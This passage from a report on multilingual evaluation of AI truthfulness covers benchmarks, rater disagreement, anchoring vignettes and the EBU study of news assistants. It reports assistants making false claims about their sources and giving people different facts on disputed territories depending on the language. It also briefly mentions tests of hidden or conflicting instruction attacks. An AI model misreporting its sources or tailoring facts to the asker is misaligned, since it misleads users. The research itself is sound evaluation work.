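Aula-Blasco and colleagues wanted a test that would work in any language and not go out of date. They kept or adapted 288 TruthfulQA questions and wrote 65 new ones, partly from lists of misconceptions in the Arabic, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish Wikipedias. They dropped questions tied to one country, such as one asking why people call dollars "bucks".

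Two outside researchers, one Japanese and one South African, then answered samples of the questions. Both chose the right answer to 96% of the questions that had a single correct option. This suggests that the answer key isn't peculiar to the Spanish and Brazilian researchers who wrote it. But both took the test in English, so we can't tell from their results whether the translations work.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues used the same 288 questions to split their own results. The LLM judge rated every instruction-tuned model much more truthful on the universal questions, with some close to 90%. They conclude that a test without local and time-bound questions will soon be too easy.

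That may be right, but the split exaggerates the effect of culture and time. Aula-Blasco and colleagues had also removed questions designed to confuse a model about which person they describe and questions with no firm scientific answer, and these ended up among the 529 "context-dependent" questions. Some may be hard simply because they are trick questions.

Developers often translate MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), at least three people reviewed each of 2,850 sampled questions. They judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

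Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the neutral ones, then compared each ranking with the one from the whole sample. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. They take this as evidence that culture distorts rankings, but neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so the neutral ranking will resemble the overall one anyway. The sensitive ranking is also noisier because it is based on only 792 questions.

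Subject matter also complicates the comparison. More than four-fifths of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models tend to do well. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones in the full set, but lower in a smaller set with 200 of each. To measure the effect of culture, evaluators should therefore compare questions within the same subject.

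Singh and colleagues started with translations from Google Translate. Professional reviewers changed 38.5% of the sampled questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, while volunteers changed 17.7% in eleven other languages. Singh and colleagues warn that the difference probably reflects the reviewers' time and resources more than the quality of the translations. If so, the volunteers' versions may still contain errors that professional reviewers would have fixed.

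### Separating language from local knowledge

INCLUDE-2.0, the collection of exam questions in 91 languages mentioned earlier, takes the opposite approach. Romanou and colleagues gathered questions written in each language and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English, so that they could test a model on both versions. They also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge required. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored as follows:

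| Kind of question | Example | Correct in the original language | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Answer depends on the place | A speed limit | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Local fact, documented worldwide | A major historical event | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Local fact, documented mainly locally | A folk practice | 75.2% | 63.3% |

The first row is a control. Physics doesn't change between languages, so something else must explain the loss of 5.6 points in English. Translation errors are an obvious possible cause, though the model may also have seen some of the exams in the original language during training. On facts documented mainly locally, the loss is 11.9 points, 6.3 more than in the control. Gemini may recall such facts better in the local language, or GPT-5.5 may have translated the local terms badly. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge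 that nobody fully checked the translations.

Most open-weight models did better in English. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, answered 34.7% of all questions correctly in the original languages and 47.0% in English. Translating the questions can help one model and hurt another, so the ranking of models may depend on the language of the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash led GPT-5.5 by 2.2 points in the original languages, but the two were practically tied in English.

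GPT-5.5 had written those English translations itself. Singh and colleagues had used Google Translate because models tend to favour their own text. The tie doesn't show that this happened here, but evaluators would do well not to use a model they are testing to translate the test.

INCLUDE-2.0 also shows why a language is a poor substitute for a country. A question about the voting age or a speed limit has no single answer in Spanish unless it names a place. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average on questions about regional facts for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay.

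### Translated, adapted or native questions

Evaluators can translate a question as it stands, adapt it to local circumstances, or have someone write a new one in the target language. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and the correct answer is "nothing". A German translation that keeps the question about the US tests whether a model knows American law when asked in German. Adapting the question to Germany, where damaging a publicly displayed flag can be a crime, changes both the correct answer and the difficulty. A German writing a new question might not ask about flags.

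| Questions | Main gain | Comparisons they permit |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Every language gets the same content | Models within a language; error rates between languages, if translation hasn't changed the difficulty and raters share a standard |
| Adapted | Local relevance with a similar topic | Models within a language; languages only with separate evidence of equal difficulty |
| Native | Questions that local people might really ask | Models within a language |
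| Native, with a translation of each | Local relevance and a matched pair | The same model on the same question in two languages, if the translation is sound |

Native Basque questions are the best way to find out which model serves Basque speakers well. The model with the best overall score on INCLUDE-2.0 was not the top model in 36 of the 91 languages, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. But if a model gets 20% of native Basque questions wrong and 10% of native Korean ones, the reason may be that the Basque questions are harder.

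Carefully translated universal questions are the safest way to compare error rates between languages, because the correct answers don't depend on the country and raters everywhere can check them. But models already get most of the existing questions right, and false alarms matter more when errors are rare, so evaluators will need universal questions harder than TruthfulQA's.

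## What if raters in different cultures disagree about what is true or how serious an error is?

Raters in different countries may disagree because one of them made a mistake, they checked different sources, the law differs between their countries, or their communities dispute the question. Training should remove the mistakes, and shared sources should settle most disagreements about evidence. But if organisers train raters to give one answer to a question whose answer depends on the country, or that governments still dispute, they only hide the disagreement.

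### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose a chatbot gives the safe daily limit of vitamin D for adults as 100 micrograms. A rater whose source gives 4,000 international units marks the answer false, although the two amounts are equal. This is a plain mistake that training should prevent. Raters make mistakes even when they share a language and can search the web. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two researchers labelled the same 109 claims from English biographies and disagreed on about 12% of them. In a joint safety test by government AI institutes, annotators occasionally changed their own verdicts when they saw the same prompt again (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

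Careful raters can still disagree if their sources differ. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared tables about mountains and lakes in five language editions. The Chinese edition gave the death rate on K2 as 29.5% and the Italian edition as 26.5%. The German table listed 80 deaths and 302 ascents, which also works out at 26.5%. A rater who relied on the Chinese page would accept "about 30%", but one who relied on the Italian page might not. Showing each rater the other's source would help, but more training wouldn't.

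Some of these differences come from old figures. One edition gave Everest's height as 8,848 metres, while the English edition gave 8,849. A newer survey is a more likely reason for this than the mountain's growth, which is the explanation Cappa and colleagues give. At two millimetres a year, Everest would need 500 years to gain a metre.

Other questions have different answers in different places. The legal age for buying beer is 16 in Germany and 20 in Japan. If a question about the legal age is flawed because it doesn't name a country, a German rater and a Japanese rater can give opposite verdicts on the same answer and both be right about their own law.

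Finally, communities may disagree about the correct answer. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023, *This Land is {Your, My} Land*) collected questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Ceuta, a city on the African coast that Spain controls and Morocco claims. They contrast such disputes with differences in customs. People can accept that weddings look different in another country, but one country's claim to a territory excludes the other's.

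A question isn't contested just because many people get it wrong. If most raters in a country believe that a halved earthworm becomes two earthworms, they are still mistaken. Mistakes are harder to distinguish from legitimate disputes when a whole community's sources are slanted. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes earlier research on 35 conflicts, which found that each Wikipedia edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible than the other side. It also describes how a concentration of power among administrators let nationalist revisionism persist in the Croatian edition, while the Serbian edition showed no comparable distortions. A rater who trusted a distorted article would have bad evidence, and evaluators shouldn't record the resulting disagreement as a legitimate dispute.

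### Models whose answers change with the language

Local-language panels can miss serious contradictions between a model's answers to a contested question in different languages. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model assigned Ceuta to Spain when asked in Spanish and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. If a Spanish panel and a Moroccan panel each follow their own government's position, both will mark the answer true, and neither will record an error. Evaluators would notice the contradiction only if they compared the answers across languages.

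Earlier models showed this pattern too. *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, and its estimates were 27% lower (±11 points) in the attacker's language. The problem persists in some later models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models gave inconsistent answers about Taiwan's status when asked in Chinese and English. The exceptions were GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2.

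A model's answers don't always favor the country whose language it is answering in. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on four East Asian disputes. Their answers often matched Korea's position when the questions were in Korean, but rarely matched Japan's when the questions were in Japanese.

The largest study, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), covers 112 languages. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. He then subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine, but it ranged from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango,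 a language of the Central African Republic. In Russian it was −45. Across 35 countries, the models leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57).

Part of this range may come from how well models understand each language rather than from politics. Suppose a model gives the pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85, for a balance of −65. If it understands another language less well and moves every answer halfway towards 50, the scores become 35 and 67.5, and the balance shrinks to −32.5, which would look like a shift towards Russia. This explanation is plausible for Sango, but much less so for Russian or Mandarin (−43), which models handle well. Most of the statements are judgements about what was justified or legitimate, so the study is better evidence about political slant than about factual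 errors.

### Response styles

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, some tend to choose the ends of a scale, and others tend to stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles.

Raters who tend to agree can raise or lower an error rate, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose Korean and French raters are both unsure about 20% of the answers. When unsure, Korean raters say yes half the time and French raters 80% of the time. If the form asks "Does this answer contain an error?", the unsure cases add 10 points to the Korean error rate and 16 to the French one. If it asks "Is this answer accurate?", they add 10 and 4. Giving each wording to half of the raters in each language would cancel the difference. Chupilkin's matched statements have the same advantage, because a model that agreed more with everything in one language would raise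 both averages equally.

Raters' tendency to favor the ends or the middle of a scale matters most when they rate how serious an error is. One panel might score three errors 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, while another scores the same errors 1, 3 and 5. Both panels average 3, but only the second gives an error a 5, the score for a critical error.

There is good evidence that people in different places use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Amartya Sen's example of self-reported illness in India. People in Kerala live longest but report by far the most illness, while people in Bihar have poor medical care and report little. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. The example doesn't show which response style is at work, and people with better access to doctors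 may simply know about more of their illnesses.

Nationality is also only a rough guide to how a particular rater will behave. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, argues that researchers who compare countries have neglected differences between individuals within one culture. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), students scored translations of a classic Chinese novel consistently higher than professors in the same language group, partly because the students were more willing to accept ambiguous expressions.

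### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues devised a way to measure these differences. Survey respondents rate themselves and several invented people, who are described in short, fixed passages called anchoring vignettes. As with bridge items, researchers use the vignette ratings to see how each respondent uses the scale, then rescale that respondent's other answers to account for it.

Evaluators of AI answers could use fixed examples of errors. In this invented case, two raters score severity from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical):

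| Case | Korean rater | French rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong year for a medicine's approval | 1 | 2 |
| Omits that the medicine should be taken with food | 2 | 4 |
| Gives ten times the maximum dose | 4 | 5 |
| **The model's answer** | **3** | **3** |

Both raters give the model's answer a 3, but they mean different things by it. The Korean rater considers the error in the answer more serious than omitting the advice about food, while the French rater considers it less serious.

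With three vignettes, the new scale has seven positions. Position 1 is below the mildest case, 2 is level with it, 3 is between the mildest and middle cases, and so on up to 7, which is above the most serious case. The Korean rater's 3 becomes a 5, and the French rater's 3 stays a 3. If the Korean rater had given the model's answer a 2 and the French rater had given it a 4, both scores would have become a 4, because each would match that rater's score for the middle case.

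*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains that some raters make this harder by giving two vignettes the same score or putting them in the wrong order. If a rater gives a 2 to both of the milder vignettes and to the model's answer, the answer's adjusted position could be 2, 3 or 4.

The method depends on two assumptions. One, called response consistency, is that raters use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. Suppose a panel scores the model's answers 0.8 points too severely and the vignettes 0.5 points too severely. The correction reduces the panel's error to 0.3 points. But if the panel scores the vignettes 0.3 points too leniently, the correction increases its error to 1.1 points. This assumption may be easier to meet with AI answers than in health surveys, because raters are judging someone else's text whether they score an answer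 or a vignette. They may still take more care if they recognise a vignette as a test.

The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case as showing the same level of the quality measured. This assumption is more doubtful for errors. An answer that tells people they can buy antibiotics without a prescription may be more dangerous in a country where pharmacies will sell them. If raters there rate the error as more serious, the method treats a real difference in harm as a difference in how they use the scale.

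The method has worked well in some tests. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a comparison of eyesight in China and Slovakia. An eye chart showed that the Slovaks saw better, but people's ratings of their own eyesight suggested the reverse. After correction with vignettes, the ratings agreed with the chart. Correcting with vignettes also reversed an implausible result in which people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico.

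Stricter tests are less encouraging. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* compared older people's ratings of mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries with objective measures. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, equivalence held in most of the African ones but failed in most of the Asian ones. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) also say that the assumptions often fail, and they tried replacing the text with pictures.

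Using vignettes to detect a problem therefore seems safer than using them to correct scores automatically. *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National Incomparability of Survey Measures* applies them to surveys from nine European countries to look for any where people use a scale differently from the rest. Vignettes also can't show whether an answer is true, which depends on evidence.

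### Studies of raters' backgrounds

Most research on how raters' backgrounds affect AI evaluation concerns safety or offence. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 173 raters in India and the United States judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. A separate group of 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities each judged another 350 such conversations. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers compared this group's majority verdicts with those of safety experts.

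The expert and crowd verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Random mistakes would not usually produce such a lopsided result, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard or noticed risks that the crowd missed.

DICES contains little evidence about whether raters in different cultures disagree on facts. Only one of its questions is about misinformation, and the overall label counts a conversation as unsafe if the rater objects on any ground. The paper also concentrates on the American raters and doesn't report how they differed from the Indian raters.

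In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions rated how offensive English social media comments were. At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Agreement was very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between one region and the others. North Americans agreed with one another somewhat more than with outsiders, but raters from China's cultural sphere did not.

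Region therefore matters, but most of the disagreement was between individuals. The figures are low partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier raters, and let half of their own raters use a personal definition of "offensive". Raters in four regions judged one comment about transgender athletes and feminism offensive, while raters in four others did not. The result of a majority vote on that comment would depend on where the organisers had recruited raters.

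More recent work doesn't fill the gap on factual claims. *PLURAL* (2026) had people in India, Brazil and Japan compare two models' answers to questions about cultural values, using prompts on which automated scores had differed most. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had raters judge how far passages in four languages leaned politically. The two English raters gave different scores on four passages in ten, but were within one point of each other on about nine in ten. Spanish, Greek and Russian had one rater each, so agreement in those languages is unknown.

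*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) examines factual correctness, but only one researcher rated each language. On one benchmark, the gap between the human marks and an LLM judge's was zero in English and Korean, 11 points in Chinese and 14 in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, the Hindi gap is only seven answers, and either the judge or the one Hindi rater could be responsible for it.

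The best evidence that people in different countries can agree on correctness is the TIMSS comparison of mathematics scorers. The studies of offence are more relevant to severity. Raters can check whether an answer gives the wrong dose, but whether that is worse than revealing someone's address depends partly on values. Khan and colleagues found that clinicians in six regions scored some psychiatric symptoms differently, even with a written scale and training.

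### Is disagreement noise or information?

Evaluators have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, which they reduce with training, clearer rules and majority votes. Psychiatric trials take this approach when they require raters everywhere to use the same definition of each symptom.

Aroyo and colleagues, by contrast, don't assume that evaluators should remove differences between groups, because those differences may reflect what people need from a system. If 40% of raters consider an answer unsafe, a majority vote labels it safe and leaves no record of their disagreement. Davani and colleagues cite research that treats disagreement as information even on objective tasks. Supporters of a single label can reply that treating every disagreement as a perspective would include careless work. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they can't yet reliably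 separate sincere differences from errors.

Neither view works for all four kinds of disagreement. The traditional view is right about mistakes. The vitamin D rater's mistake about units isn't a different perspective, and reporting that 20% of raters rejected a true answer would mislead readers about whether it is true. But majority voting works poorly if most raters share the mistake.

When raters have different evidence, their disagreement is a useful warning that evaluators should check the facts. The result of a vote on K2's death rate would depend on how many raters read Italian or German and how many read Chinese, not on the actual rate. Once evaluators find the better figure, they no longer need to preserve the disagreement.

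A legal question has one correct answer in each jurisdiction. The minimum age for buying beer is 16 in Germany and 20 in Japan, so it would make no sense to have German and Japanese raters vote on the answer or to average their answers to 18.

Keeping disagreement is most justified for contested questions, but a pooled percentage is misleading there too. If six Spanish and four Moroccan raters each follow their own government's position on Ceuta, the 60–40 split only reflects how many raters were hired from each country. Evaluators should report each group's verdicts separately. They should do the same for severity ratings, where a gap between groups may reflect real differences in priorities.

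Li and colleagues accept that a model might adapt to cultural norms, but argue that it shouldn't give people different facts according to what they may want to hear. That seems right. Evaluators can record that two communities disagree without accepting a model that agrees with each.

### How to record each kind

Raters often can't tell at first why they disagree. Evaluators could have them look at the item again, exchange sources, and state which country and date they had in mind. If they still disagree and each side can cite serious sources, the question is probably contested.

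| Reason | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Correct the label | The original label and the correction |
| Different evidence | Show both sources to both raters | The source used and its date; "unresolved" if neither is better |
| Place or law | Add a jurisdiction and date to the question | Both, or a separate verdict for each country |
| Contested question | Ask whether the answer describes the dispute correctly | "Contested", with the verdicts of each group |
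| Different views of severity | Check how raters use the scale | The spread of ratings in each panel |

Evaluators can make many contested questions answerable by rewording them. Spanish and Moroccan raters should both be able to accept that Spain controls Ceuta and Morocco claims it. Of the 251 territories in the dataset by Li and colleagues, 161 had one known controller, so evaluators could ask who controls them without asking who should control them. Raters can give a separate label, such as "one-sided", to an answer that presents one side's claim as settled fact.

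*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of obscure facts, dropped a question about Loaita Cay, an islet that China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim. For some other disputed places, it kept the answer given in Wikidata, a public database, and noted the problem. When several answers were equally good, it accepted any of them, such as the name of any of the three founders of a cinema in Tangier.

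Evaluators should fix the rules for scoring contested answers before anyone sees the results, because they can change the score considerably. Suppose 20 of 200 answers concern contested questions, and 18 of the other 180 are false. The error rate is 10% if contested answers are left out, 9% if they all count as true and 19% if they all count as false. If a Korean panel counts them as true and a French panel counts them as false, the languages will appear to differ by ten points even though the panels agree about every other answer.

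Raters can use a "contested" label to avoid a difficult check, so each panel should report how often it used one. Vij and colleagues added an "N.A." category during their joint test to capture edge cases, and recommend clearer rules for ambiguous ones. Readers also need to know who the raters were. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a field for raters' demographics, where evaluators could state that a Spanish-language panel came from Mexico rather than Spain.

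## How have multinational evaluations of AI answers been run, and what can they support?

Public broadcasters and government institutes have each run large evaluations of AI answers in ten or more languages. The results are good evidence about which models do better and which errors are common, but weak evidence about which language gets the worst answers, because each panel judged only answers to questions in its own language. Researchers have also built smaller datasets and reported how well the raters agreed, and one team had two panels judge the same answers.

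### Journalists in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Eighteen translated the questions and four asked them in English. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so the study had 23 panels.

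The questions came from real audience searches. The broadcasters began each one with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how the assistants treated the broadcasters' reporting. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the assistants. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added. That is about twelve journalists per panel and, if each answer was rated only once, about eleven answers per journalist.

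The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion presented as fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to their broadcaster. They graded each kind of problem as absent, minor or significant. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The EBU reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had a significant sourcing problem and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. Counting minor problems raises the overall figure to 81%, so the result depends heavily on how raters distinguish minor problems from significant ones.

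The organisers hid the assistants' names and gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of minor and significant problems. They also told the journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later news would not make a correct answer count as an error. But the EBU describes no certification test, gives no agreement statistics and doesn't say how many journalists rated each answer.

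Each broadcaster's project team then rechecked every significant problem its journalists had reported, and the central team checked the data again. Because these teams reviewed only reported problems, they could remove false alarms but not find missed errors, which on its own would make 45% an underestimate. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, and this may have made some journalists stricter.

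### What the broadcasters' figures can support

The comparison between assistants is the most reliable part of the study, because every panel judged all four assistants on the same questions, so a panel's strictness affected all of their results. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

However, Gemini's result may depend on how the prompts were worded. Most of its problems were with sourcing. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two assistants. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the instruction to use the broadcaster's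 sources. If so, people who ask about the news without that instruction would see fewer of these errors. These claims may also have let journalists recognise Gemini's answers even without seeing its name.

Comparisons between panels are much less reliable. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the 23 panels. The last column gives roughly the range to expect by chance if every panel had the same underlying rate.

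| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest and highest panel | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% to 67% | 36% to 54% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% | 23% to 39% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% to 40% | 13% to 27% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% | 8% to 20% |

Chance therefore explains only part of the spread. The assistants may give worse answers in some languages, some broadcasters may have less material online for the assistants to find, and some panels may be stricter. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and accepts that panels probably interpreted the scale somewhat differently.

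Its data could still be used to study strictness. Four panels worked in English, three in German and three in French. If panels that share a language differ almost as much as panels that don't, language is probably not the main cause of the spread. The test would be rough because each broadcaster had asked for its own sources and so received different answers.

The EBU found that answers with no link to a source were significantly rarer in English. This difference doesn't depend on how strict the evaluators were, because a computer can count such answers by searching for "http".

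The EBU also gives a more striking but less convincing example. Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT both asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. Radio-Canada's answer, from ChatGPT, was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. VRT's answer, from Perplexity, was that he was mainly targeting the European Union. The EBU presents these as different "facts" for different users, but the difference could come entirely from the assistants rather than from where or in what language the broadcasters asked.

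The EBU measured change over time more carefully. In an earlier round that the BBC ran alone, 51% of answers had a significant problem. The EBU compared that figure only with the rate for the BBC's share of the new study, which was 37%. Comparing it with the new study's overall rate of 45% would have mixed changes in the assistants with the judgements of 21 other broadcasters.

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so the 14-point fall has a margin of error of about eight points. Improvements in the assistants may not explain the whole fall. The organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. But the second round used the free versions of the assistants, unlike the first, and this may have made the improvement look smaller.

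### A joint test by government institutes

In January 2026, Vij and colleagues described a joint safety test in ten languages. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are now old. They tested whether the models would help with things like crimes and privacy violations, so the scores provide little evidence about truthfulness. The method is still useful for planning a truthfulness study.

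The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, often by correcting machine translations. Singapore ran the models and wrote a shared guide for raters. Each institute then judged the answers in one to three languages. Raters decided whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was acceptable, meaning that it did not enable or encourage harm. Farsi and Telugu each had only one rater. South Korea had four reviewers, who in several cases disagreed significantly.

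Evaluators using the same guide could still apply different standards. The Canadian institute had the prompts translated into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his Canadian copyright expired 50 years later. British copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so a British rater could correctly reject an answer that a Canadian rater correctly accepts.

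The models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its "Telugu" score is mostly a score for English answers. Evaluators of truthfulness would have to decide which panel should judge such answers and whether answering in the wrong language counts as a failure.

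A model could also appear safe because it answered poorly. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. A truthfulness test has a similar weakness if it accepts answers that make no claims.

Vij and colleagues try to separate differences between answers from differences between raters. They report that when a model's English answer and its answer in another language received different verdicts, the content differed in more than 80% of cases, which they take as reassurance about the subjectivity of the ratings.

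The institutes don't say outright who sorted the cases. The chapters on individual languages suggest that this was mostly done by the institutes that had judged those languages, so people may have been deciding whether their own strictness had affected the verdicts. The sorting was also hard, because two answers can differ in content without that difference being the reason for the verdicts. To find out whether it was, the institutes would have needed each rater to judge both answers.

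Even if the sorting is right, a small share of mismatches can account for a larger share of the gap between languages. In its tests of hidden or conflicting instructions, the South Korean institute counted 127 mismatches due to content. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29, a net gap of 69 against Korean. The institute attributed another 19 mismatches to the raters, and all 19 counted against Korean. Those 19 made up 13% of all 146 mismatches but 22% of the total net gap of 88.

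### Research datasets and their agreement figures

Researchers who build datasets are more likely to report agreement. *SEAHORSE* (2023) contains 96,645 summaries of articles in six languages. Among other things, raters judged whether the article supported everything in the summary. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) introduced XOR-AttriQA, for which raters judged whether a passage supported a short answer. Both datasets measure attribution rather than truthfulness.

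In *HalluVerse25* (2025) and the similar *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), native speakers compared an original text with an edited version and checked whether the edit had introduced an error. This is easier than ordinary fact-checking because they can see from the original where to look.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Agreement measure | Result by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEAHORSE* (attribution) | One for most, three for some | Pairs of ratings that match | German 81%, Spanish 74%, Turkish 74%, Russian 71%, English 69%, Vietnamese 68% |
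| Muller and colleagues | Three | Ratings that match the majority | Bengali 92%, Finnish 91%, Telugu 90%, Russian 90%, Japanese 86% |
| *HalluVerse25* | Two | Kappa | Turkish 0.81, English 0.75, Arabic 0.72 |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Two | Kappa | English 0.83, Arabic 0.79, Turkish 0.76, Hindi 0.74 |

The percentages in the first two rows look further apart than they are. A rater's own vote counts towards the majority, so three people tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time. At 86% agreement, the three Japanese raters split two to one on about 42% of the items.

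The ranking of languages by kappa isn't stable either. Turkish had the highest kappa in *HalluVerse25* but came behind English and Arabic in *Halluverse-M^3*. With two raters per language, kappa depends heavily on who the raters are and which texts they get. *Halluverse-M^3* treats its kappas as a sign that raters understood the guidelines consistently, but the kappas only show this within each language.

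To train its raters, *SEAHORSE* had each one judge 20 to 30 summaries from a set of 109 with gold ratings. Those who did well could start work, and the others received feedback and judged another 10 to 20, repeating this as needed. Agreement on attribution was still modest, with an alpha of 0.47 across all languages. Most summaries have only one rating, so individual labels are not very reliable, but averages over thousands of them can separate good systems from bad ones.

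Its raters for languages other than English were all bilingual and worked from the same English instructions, with examples in their own language. This avoids the risk that a translated label is harsher than the original. It would also have made bridge items easy to add, because every panel could have judged the same English summaries.

Attribution scores can differ greatly from truthfulness scores. Muller and colleagues tested a system that searches Wikipedia before it answers. In Japanese, only 53% of the system's answers that matched the reference answer were supported by any passage it found. In Telugu, the system answered that the largest organ in the human body is the skin and found a passage supporting this, but the reference answer was the liver.

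### One set of answers, two panels

Muller and colleagues also came closest to linking the panels. Speakers of each language judged the items in that language, and English speakers judged Google Translate's English versions of many of the same items. Both panels decided each item by a majority vote of three raters. Their verdicts differed on 4.1% of the Telugu items, 5.2% of the Japanese, 6.7% of the Bengali, 7.5% of the Russian and 10.5% of the Finnish.

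This is encouraging because ordinary disagreement could explain most of it. If each rater errs independently on 10% of items, 91% of ratings will match the majority, which is about the level most of these panels reached. Two such panels would reach different verdicts on about 5% of items even if they read the same text.

The figures don't show whether one panel was stricter, because they don't include the direction of the disagreements. The attribution rates would be 10.5 points apart if the Finnish speakers said "supported" and the English speakers "not supported" in every case where they differed, but identical if the disagreements were split evenly between the two directions.

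Translation did not seem to do much harm. In four of the five languages, the panels disagreed no more often on passages that Google had translated out of English than on the whole set, and a manual review found no disagreement that a translation error had caused. But the experts who checked some of the ratings worked from translated questions and answers, so they could have overlooked errors that only a reader of the original would notice. (The paper also says that Telugu raters agreed better when they worked in Telugu, but its own figures show the reverse, 90.3% in Telugu and 98.4% in English.)

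One disagreement between English and Telugu speakers may reflect background knowledge. The question was how many countries there are in the United States, the answer was 50, and the passage mentioned 50 states. The English speakers accepted the passage as support for the answer, but the Telugu speakers did not. Muller and colleagues suggest that people familiar with the US read the question more loosely. The Telugu speakers were arguably right, since a state is not a country.

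### When raters have to mark the exact words

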